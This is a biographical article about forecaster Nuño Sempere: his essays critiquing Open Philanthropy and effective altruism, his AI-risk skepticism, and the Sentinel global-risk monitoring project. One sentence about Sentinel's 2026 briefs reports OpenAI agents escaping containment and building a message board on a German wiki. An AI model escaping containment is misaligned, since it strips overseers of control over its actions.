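Sempere's Forecasting Newsletter reported on new platforms and prediction markets and discussed research on forecasting. In his price list, he gave two editions as an example of a 100-hour project. He says that the newsletter gained a few thousand subscribers, and that he abandoned it and later restarted it.

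He now publishes his essays on his own blog, Measure is unceasing, instead of the EA Forum. He gives three reasons for the move. He thinks the forum's moderators are too censorious and have banned some disagreeable people he likes. He finds the site cluttered and pushy, and wrote his own minimal interface for reading it. These complaints also made him notice that he was keeping his research on a site he didn't control and that was run with different goals from his.

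Some forum users replied that the banned people he cited had been rude and had contributed little. Sempere answered that they had picked his weakest example. His break with the forum was partial, since much of his older research is still there and he continued to comment in 2025.

### Criticism of effective altruist institutions

Sempere's best-known evaluation covered the about $200 million that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave to US criminal justice reform between 2013 and 2021. *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (Sempere, 2022) argued that the money would have done more good in global health, and that the organisation could have realised this sooner.

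He modelled an ambitious national reform costing $2 billion to $20 billion, with a 1 to 10% chance of cutting the prison population by a quarter to three quarters. He multiplied the number of people freed by the years of prison avoided and by the harm of a year in prison, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health. His range for that harm was 0.2 to 6 QALYs, so at the upper end a year in prison was far worse than being dead.

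Commenters then found a mistake in how he had averaged the results. Suppose a $1 million programme is equally likely to produce 10 or 1,000 QALYs. The cost per QALY is either $100,000 or $1,000, which averages $50,500. But the programme produces 505 QALYs on average, at an expected cost of about $1,980 each. Averaging the ratios lets the bad outcomes dominate. Sempere added corrected figures within a week:

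| Cost per QALY | Range | First average | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| National criminal justice reform | $1,300–290,000 | $76,000 | $8,160 |
| One standout project, such as closing the Rikers jail | $200–19,000 | $5,000 | $837 |
| GiveDirectly (cash for poor households) | $160–2,700 | $900 | $690 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | $90–800 | — | $245 |

The correction matters most for the standout project, which went from more than five times as expensive as GiveDirectly to about 20% more expensive. The inputs are too rough to support a gap that small. National reform still looks about twelve times as expensive as GiveDirectly. However, the main model leaves out the money saved on prisons and any crimes by the people released, which Sempere named among its weakest points.

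His complaint about timing is stronger, because it doesn't depend on his model. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that it was increasingly hard for other causes to match GiveWell's top charities. Its programme officer said in 2020 that it estimated criminal justice reform to be about a quarter as valuable as those charities. Yet it gave about half of the $200 million after the 2019 post, including $50 million to turn the programme into an independent organisation, Just Impact. Sempere suggested paying outsiders to look for flaws in big decisions, and letting trusted advisers bet against those decisions.

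Open Philanthropy's staff, who read the review before publication, told Sempere that the original decision was based on rough calculations, the value of learning about the field and the chance to influence other money. *Criminal Justice Reform*, Open Philanthropy's write-up of the cause as of May 2014, does describe its views as preliminary. Sempere suspected the funders' progressive politics also played some part, but had no direct evidence. Open Philanthropy still called the cause "important, valuable, and broadly underfunded" when it announced the spin-off. Another critic of the grants thought QALYs were the wrong test, since the aim was to build a movement that could win reforms later. This critic thought the real failing was neglect of public safety.

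By March 2024 Sempere's criticism had widened to the whole effective altruism movement. In *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism* (Sempere, 2024), he wrote that he found the philosophy attractive but thought the institutions depended too much on one fortune. He estimated that Open Philanthropy provided around 90% of the movement's funding, partly by guessing what everyone else gave.

He thought this dependence did less harm in global health, where a charity can win funding by showing that it is cost-effective. No one has a reliable way to compare two AI safety projects, so funding there depends on the judgment of a few busy grantmakers. People compete for their attention, which favours charm and connections over skill at the work. He also complained that critics had no clear way to be heard, and that leaders warned ordinary members against risky independent projects while taking large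 risks themselves. He advised readers to keep the option to leave and to use it more often.

In one example, he contrasted Open Philanthropy's $8.5 million for the forecasting site Metaculus with Scott Alexander's small grants, which he found much more exciting. He had received one of those grants himself, for Metaforecast, so the comparison calls for some caution.

One reader replied that effective altruism is a set of ideas that would survive the loss of any funder, and that the essay's hostile language made its good points easier to dismiss. The reader also noted that many people had drawn the opposite lesson from FTX's collapse, that the movement had been too willing to maximise. Sempere answered that people arrive for the ideas but end up working to please a few funders and employers, which is hard to notice when thinking only about the ideas. He still thought the movement needed more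 ambition and measurement, but did not claim that more would always be better. In a later forum comment, he acknowledged that he might have had more impact in the United States if being there had helped him raise money and coordinate with donors.

### AI risk and the limits of forecasting

In *Skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), Sempere also explained why he was uneasy about some of the movement's most alarming estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He still thought the risk was important but objected to treating it as close to certain.

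One of his reasons was selection. If a community spends far more effort looking for arguments that AI is dangerous than for arguments that it is not, it will end up with more arguments for danger even if everyone is honest. He also distrusted the social pressure in places like the San Francisco Bay Area, where newcomers often came to see the risk as higher. His third reason was that the case for doom often relied on a long chain of vague concepts, with room for error at every step. Six steps that are each 80% likely give only a 26% chance that all of them hold.

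Critics replied that a chain could be the wrong model, since a catastrophe might come about in several ways. Three independent routes with a 26% chance each would give a total risk of about 60%. They also argued that after such long debate, few big considerations could remain undiscovered, and that people outside the movement faced social pressure to dismiss the risk.

Sempere had also wondered whether older fears about AI still applied to systems built with deep learning. One reader replied that deep learning made matters worse, because a trained network can behave well without anyone knowing why. Sempere thanked the reader but said that the reply stated many beliefs without giving reasons for them. His own selection argument is a reason to lower a high estimate, but it isn't enough to determine whether 80% should become 50% or 5%.

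Sempere (2023) doubted that better forecasting would settle such disputes. He explained why in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, written that November with early input from Yagudin. Forecasters improve by checking their predictions against outcomes, which takes too long when the outcomes are decades away. Short contests can also reward forecasters for dismissing small risks. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one, and a forecaster who always said 0% would then score better than one who always said 2%.

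Many of the important questions are also hard to define. Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of "human-level" AI. Even the price of computing power becomes unclear when a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. Other questions resolve too late to be useful, or create incentives that distort the answers. For example, forecasters have little reason to bet that AI will bring unimaginable wealth, because their winnings would matter less in that world. Sempere also complained that most AI questions, such as how many papers researchers would publish, did not inform any decision.

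He worried most that nobody had thought of the right possibilities. Updating on evidence works only if the truth is among the starting hypotheses, and he noted that even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had studied AI risk for years, failed to foresee the rise of language models. He still thought forecasting compared well with punditry and perhaps with scenario planning, though not with a brilliant theorist at their best.

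He suggested three ways to proceed. The one needing the fewest resources was to give more weight to the long-term forecasts of people who did well on short-term AI questions. He called this a Faustian bargain because the two skills may differ. Another was to write down explicit hypotheses about AI, turn pundits' worldviews into probabilities and listen less to pundits whose predictions failed. He hoped this might reveal developments six months to two years earlier. The one needing the most resources was to identify which decisions needed better foresight and build new forecasting methods around them.

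## Founding and running Sentinel

Sempere's doubts about forecasting AI decades ahead led him to Sentinel, a project that mostly looks weeks or months ahead. It began in early 2024 as a low-cost revival of someone else's plan. Sempere runs it with the software engineer Rai Sur, and it monitors the news for signs of global catastrophes, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war.

### From ALERT to Sentinel

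Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, and Gavin Leech, a client of Sempere's consultancy, planned to set up ALERT, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team, with a list of reservists to call on in a crisis. They were inspired by Epidemic Forecasting, a project during the COVID-19 pandemic that Sempere had taken part in. In Sentinel's account of its origins, Sempere writes that they intended ALERT to be more prestigious and expensive than Sentinel, and that it "failed to coalesce" after several attempts.

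Sempere thought a smaller, more casual version could work. He had seen the invasion of Ukraine coming and made money from it, but was disappointed that he hadn't helped more people get out of Ukraine or Russia. People had told him that Samotsvety's nuclear estimates were useful for making decisions. He had also come to think that nobody can foresee the exact form of a threat years in advance, but that a good forecaster might foresee it a few weeks or months before it arrives.

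Sentinel's first $10,000 came in March 2024 through Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. Sempere names Joel Becker, Isaak Freeman and Leech as donors, and he added some of the profits from Shapley Maximizers. By July the project had four forecasters and ten emergency volunteers, and had also received money from a private donor and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of QURI's main funders.

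ALERT passed on less than Sempere had hoped. Some of its members helped, and one of its offshoots promised money, but he never received its list of reservists. The old organisers sent the reservists a new sign-up form instead, and the project lost most of them.

Sempere first reused the name "ALERT", but Quinn Dougherty and Nathaniel Cooke, who were helping him, disliked that the acronym included "longtermist", which refers to a concern for humanity's long-run future. The name then became "Alert", no longer an acronym, until Kulveit insisted on a different one.

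Cooke also worked with Sempere on an introduction to ways of thinking about risk other than forecasting, which Sempere edited and published. Sempere says they parted because they disagreed deeply about how to run the project. By his account, Cooke wanted the group to make decisions democratically, while Sempere preferred to delegate them quickly to individuals.

### From news item to warning

Sentinel uses software to filter millions of news items a week for a handful of forecasters. Sempere wrote the first version, which continuously searched the news for certain keywords, passed the results to a large language model, and emailed the forecasters when the model rated something urgent enough. He says the early version was "underbaked and overwhelming" but has since become manageable.

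Sentinel later built tools to follow Twitter and, in 2025, Reddit. To save money, it has a cheap model read everything first and passes only what that model selects to a more expensive one. In their November 2025 appeal for funds, *Sentinel* (Sur and Sempere, 2025), the founders estimated that even a shallow reading would cost about 50 cents per Reddit community, or about $50,000 for the 100,000 communities they wanted to cover. They were then spending about $500 a month on all their AI models.

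The forecasters discuss the remaining items and turn the worrying ones into questions with definite answers. When mpox was spreading in Africa in the summer of 2024, for example, Sentinel asked whether the World Health Organization would declare an international emergency and whether at least ten countries outside Africa would record a case by the end of the year. The forecasters give a probability for each question, so readers can see how serious they expect a threat to become and check later whether they were right.

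The results go into a free weekly brief. Sempere recruited the forecasters and led them for a few weeks, then had them take turns leading. The newsletter directory Reletter had counted 108 issues of the brief, now called *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, by June 2026. At one issue a week, the first would have appeared around May 2024.

If the forecasters think a catastrophe may be coming, they are supposed to alert Sentinel's emergency team and then the public. The forecasters and the emergency team then work out together what might happen next.

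Sentinel's forecasts can be hard to grade, as one from late 2025 shows. In early November, Sentinel put the chance of a US airstrike on Venezuelan soil before December at 52%, with a range of 36% to 65%, down from 61% a week earlier. No airstrike happened by then, so the 52% forecast had a Brier score of 0.27 and the 61% forecast 0.37. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But on 3 January 2026, the United States bombed targets in and around Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

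The forecasters scored slightly worse than a coin toss on this question, but readers with family or staff in Venezuela had two months' notice of a serious danger. The question would have resolved "yes" if its deadline had been 31 January. Sentinel had given its emergency team low priority that year, so the warning reached people mainly through the brief.

Sentinel also raised the possibility of a war with Iran early. On 26 January, in *Trump walks back Greenland threats, US sends warships to the Middle East* (2026), its forecasters considered whether the US would strike Iranian territory before April. The April brief *US seizes Iranian cargo ship, Iran-US peace talks uncertain, cyberattack estimates* (Sempere, 2026) covered the conflict's later course, and by October the headlines routinely referred to "the Iran war".

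Each headline also carries a coloured symbol, apparently for the overall level of alarm. It was green on 26 January, when the warships were on their way, which may be defensible because a regional war is not a global catastrophe. It was yellow for all nine weekly briefs from 7 September to 2 November 2026. Readers therefore learn much less from the colour than from the probabilities.

### The emergency team

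Sempere and Sur wanted Sentinel to act on its warnings as well as publish them. Their favourite example is VaccinateCA, a volunteer group that phoned pharmacies to find out which had COVID-19 vaccine, then published the answers. Doses were going to waste at the end of the day because nobody had the job of telling people where to find them. The founders hoped to have capable people ready before the next such failure.

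According to Sempere, the team's one test came when Iran attacked Israel. Sentinel had warning a week ahead and again the day before, and part of the team met during and after the strikes. The members learned how to assemble faster next time but took no action.

Sempere doesn't date the episode. Iran attacked Israel directly in April and October 2024, and he probably means April, because he wrote his account when the team had nine members and it had ten by July. If so, the warning is less impressive, because US officials were publicly predicting an attack in the days before it came.

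In 2025 the founders gave emergency work less priority because they lacked the money for it. They had also decided that a fixed reserve team was too limiting, and proposed an open system where volunteers could sign up for alerts and list their skills. The system would cost $130,000 to build and run for a year. They also wanted $150,000 a year for someone to lead the work, $45,000 for three practice drills and a $100,000 fund that they could spend within 24 hours. By November 2025 they had raised none of the $425,000 total.

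By July 2026 Sentinel described the team as "somewhat inactive" and was still thinking of hiring a leader for it. The nine people on the list included Sempere, Sur, Leech and David Denkenberger, the founder of ALLFED, which Sempere had evaluated in 2021.

Some early sceptics thought Sentinel should only forecast and leave the response to others. The founders answered that a team attached to the forecasters could respond sooner, and that starting even one day earlier might save many lives. That is plausible for a crisis like the vaccine rollout, where a few people with phones and a website could help, but it is much less clear what nine volunteers could do about missiles. Sur and Sempere believe that much of Sentinel's impact depends on what happens after it detects a catastrophe, but this is the part of its work with the fewest results so far.

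### People, money and readers

Sur, who joined as co-founder, had previously co-founded Alongside, a cryptocurrency business that raised over $13 million, and served as its chief technology officer. Before that he worked at Microsoft on software for training AI models. He deals with Sentinel's donors and shares its leadership with Sempere, whose title in 2024 was head of foresight. In 2025 Sur spent a month working out how to produce podcasts.

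In November 2025 Sentinel had about $700,000 of the $1.6 million its founders wanted. It was spending about $300,000 a year, so it could have continued at the same size for more than two years. Most of the extra money was for growth. The founders wanted to go from half an engineer to three, and to raise spending on forecasters from about $85,000 a year to $264,000.

The five forecasters worked part-time for less than the market rate. They included Vidur Kapur, who also forecasts for Samotsvety and a hedge fund, and Tolga Bilge, a policy researcher at the campaign group ControlAI. About half the team leaned left and half right, which the founders think makes Sentinel's warnings more credible to readers on the right.

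The newsletter grew from 552 subscribers in November 2024 to 3,936 a year later. A month before the appeal, Sempere had complained that builders of forecasting software neglect distribution, and he and Sur had clearly tried to avoid that mistake. Although every issue was free, 39 readers paid a total of $26,100 a year, an average of nearly $670 each. The founders say they have readers at the big AI companies and in the US government. These are good people to warn, but having them as readers doesn't show that any of them has acted on a warning.

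When a reader of the appeal asked whether the team could earn money on prediction markets, Sempere replied that doing it well would take too much of his time. He was keeping the idea in reserve "in case Sentinel fails".

Sentinel reported a Brier score of 0.1777 but said it was unclear what to compare this with, because it does not choose questions for their difficulty. In early November 2025, for example, its forecasters gave a 2.2% chance that the US would conduct an explosive nuclear test before 2027, and 52% on the Venezuela question. If those probabilities are right, the lowest possible expected score is about 0.02 on the first question and 0.25 on the second. A team could therefore lower its average by asking more questions with near-certain answers.

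The founders suggested comparing their score with Metaculus's on AI questions, or with the scores of individual Samotsvety members. Neither comparison would help much, because those forecasters answered different questions. A fairer test would compare Sentinel's probabilities with market prices on the same questions on the same day.

Sempere still does much of the weekly work. RSS Parrot's *Sentinel Minutes*, an automatic copy of the newsletter's feed, lists him as an author of all nine briefs from 7 September to 2 November 2026, including one he wrote alone. AI came first in every summary. The briefs covered OpenAI agents that had escaped containment and built a message board on a German wiki, a wave of cyberattacks, and a $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The team also published a special report on the rising cost of government borrowing. Much of the AI news came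 from the companies' own announcements, so the forecasters mostly picked out what mattered and said what might follow.

### How much risk Sentinel says it averts

Sur and Sempere estimate that a fully funded Sentinel would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) by 0.035 percentage points, or about one chance in 2,900. Their range is 0.004 to 0.11 percentage points.

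To judge whether that is good value, they imagine that the world has $20 billion to spend on preventing a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, an average of $20 million for each of the 1,000 basis points. Sentinel's central estimate is about $460,000 per basis point, less than a fortieth of that. Even at the bottom of their range, the cost is about $3.7 million per basis point.

These figures are weak evidence that Sentinel is cost-effective. Nobody can observe a fall of 0.035 percentage points in the risk of extinction, so the estimate can't be checked against outcomes as an ordinary forecast can. The people who chose the inputs also needed the money, and Sempere had learned from reworking ALLFED's model how much the choice of inputs can matter.

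The range offers no real protection either, because it covers only the uncertainty the founders built into their model. The estimate also assumes full funding, which they did not have, and the true figure could be below 0.4 if the emergency team never acts. Warnings work only if people act on them, so by the logic of Sempere's essay on Shapley values, those people would deserve part of the credit for any success.

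Sur and Sempere say their estimate may be too optimistic. They also think it leaves out some benefits, such as helping people understand the news, and they invite readers to try their own inputs.

### Short-range monitoring and long scenarios

Sentinel's founders argue that a team watching events as they happen needs fewer assumptions than someone writing a detailed scenario, and can change its mind within days. They think scenarios that stack one assumption on another have a poor record, because something the scenario left out usually intervenes. For example, public anger about data centres' water use might slow AI down, much as public fear ended nuclear power in Germany, or autonomous drones might matter sooner than chatbots.

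They don't want everyone to work this way. They call the research groups Epoch and METR, which track AI trends and test AI systems, immensely valuable in some futures but "too brittle" in many others. They claim that people trying to prevent catastrophes spend too little on quick reactions.

They named the AI Futures Project as an example of the opposite approach. Its best-known work is AI 2027, a detailed story of how AI might advance to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-founded Samotsvety, is one of the project's forecasters.

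AI 2027 has held up better than the founders' argument would suggest. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace on measures they could quantify, and that most of its other predictions for 2025 were on schedule. By July 2026, newer data had raised the figure to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but predictions that specific could have turned out much worse.

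Then progress sped up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the AI-driven part of the speed-up five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development.

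Sentinel's founders could fairly reply that the acceleration surprised the scenario's authors too. As recently as August, the most bullish of them had given only even odds of such an AI before 2029. But a reader who had taken AI 2027 seriously in 2025 would have been better prepared for 2026 than one who waited for weekly news. Preparation is the main reason to write long scenarios. A few weeks' warning is too short for governments to write laws or for researchers to work out how to control a new kind of AI. In Sempere's own experience with Ukraine, two weeks was enough time to place a bet but not to help many people leave.

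Another difficulty with Sentinel's choice of staff is that skill at judging wars and elections may not carry over to AI. Kapur and Bilge are both superforecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Todd did not score Sentinel's forecasts, and a team that revises its views every week can correct a mistake sooner than someone who answered a survey once.
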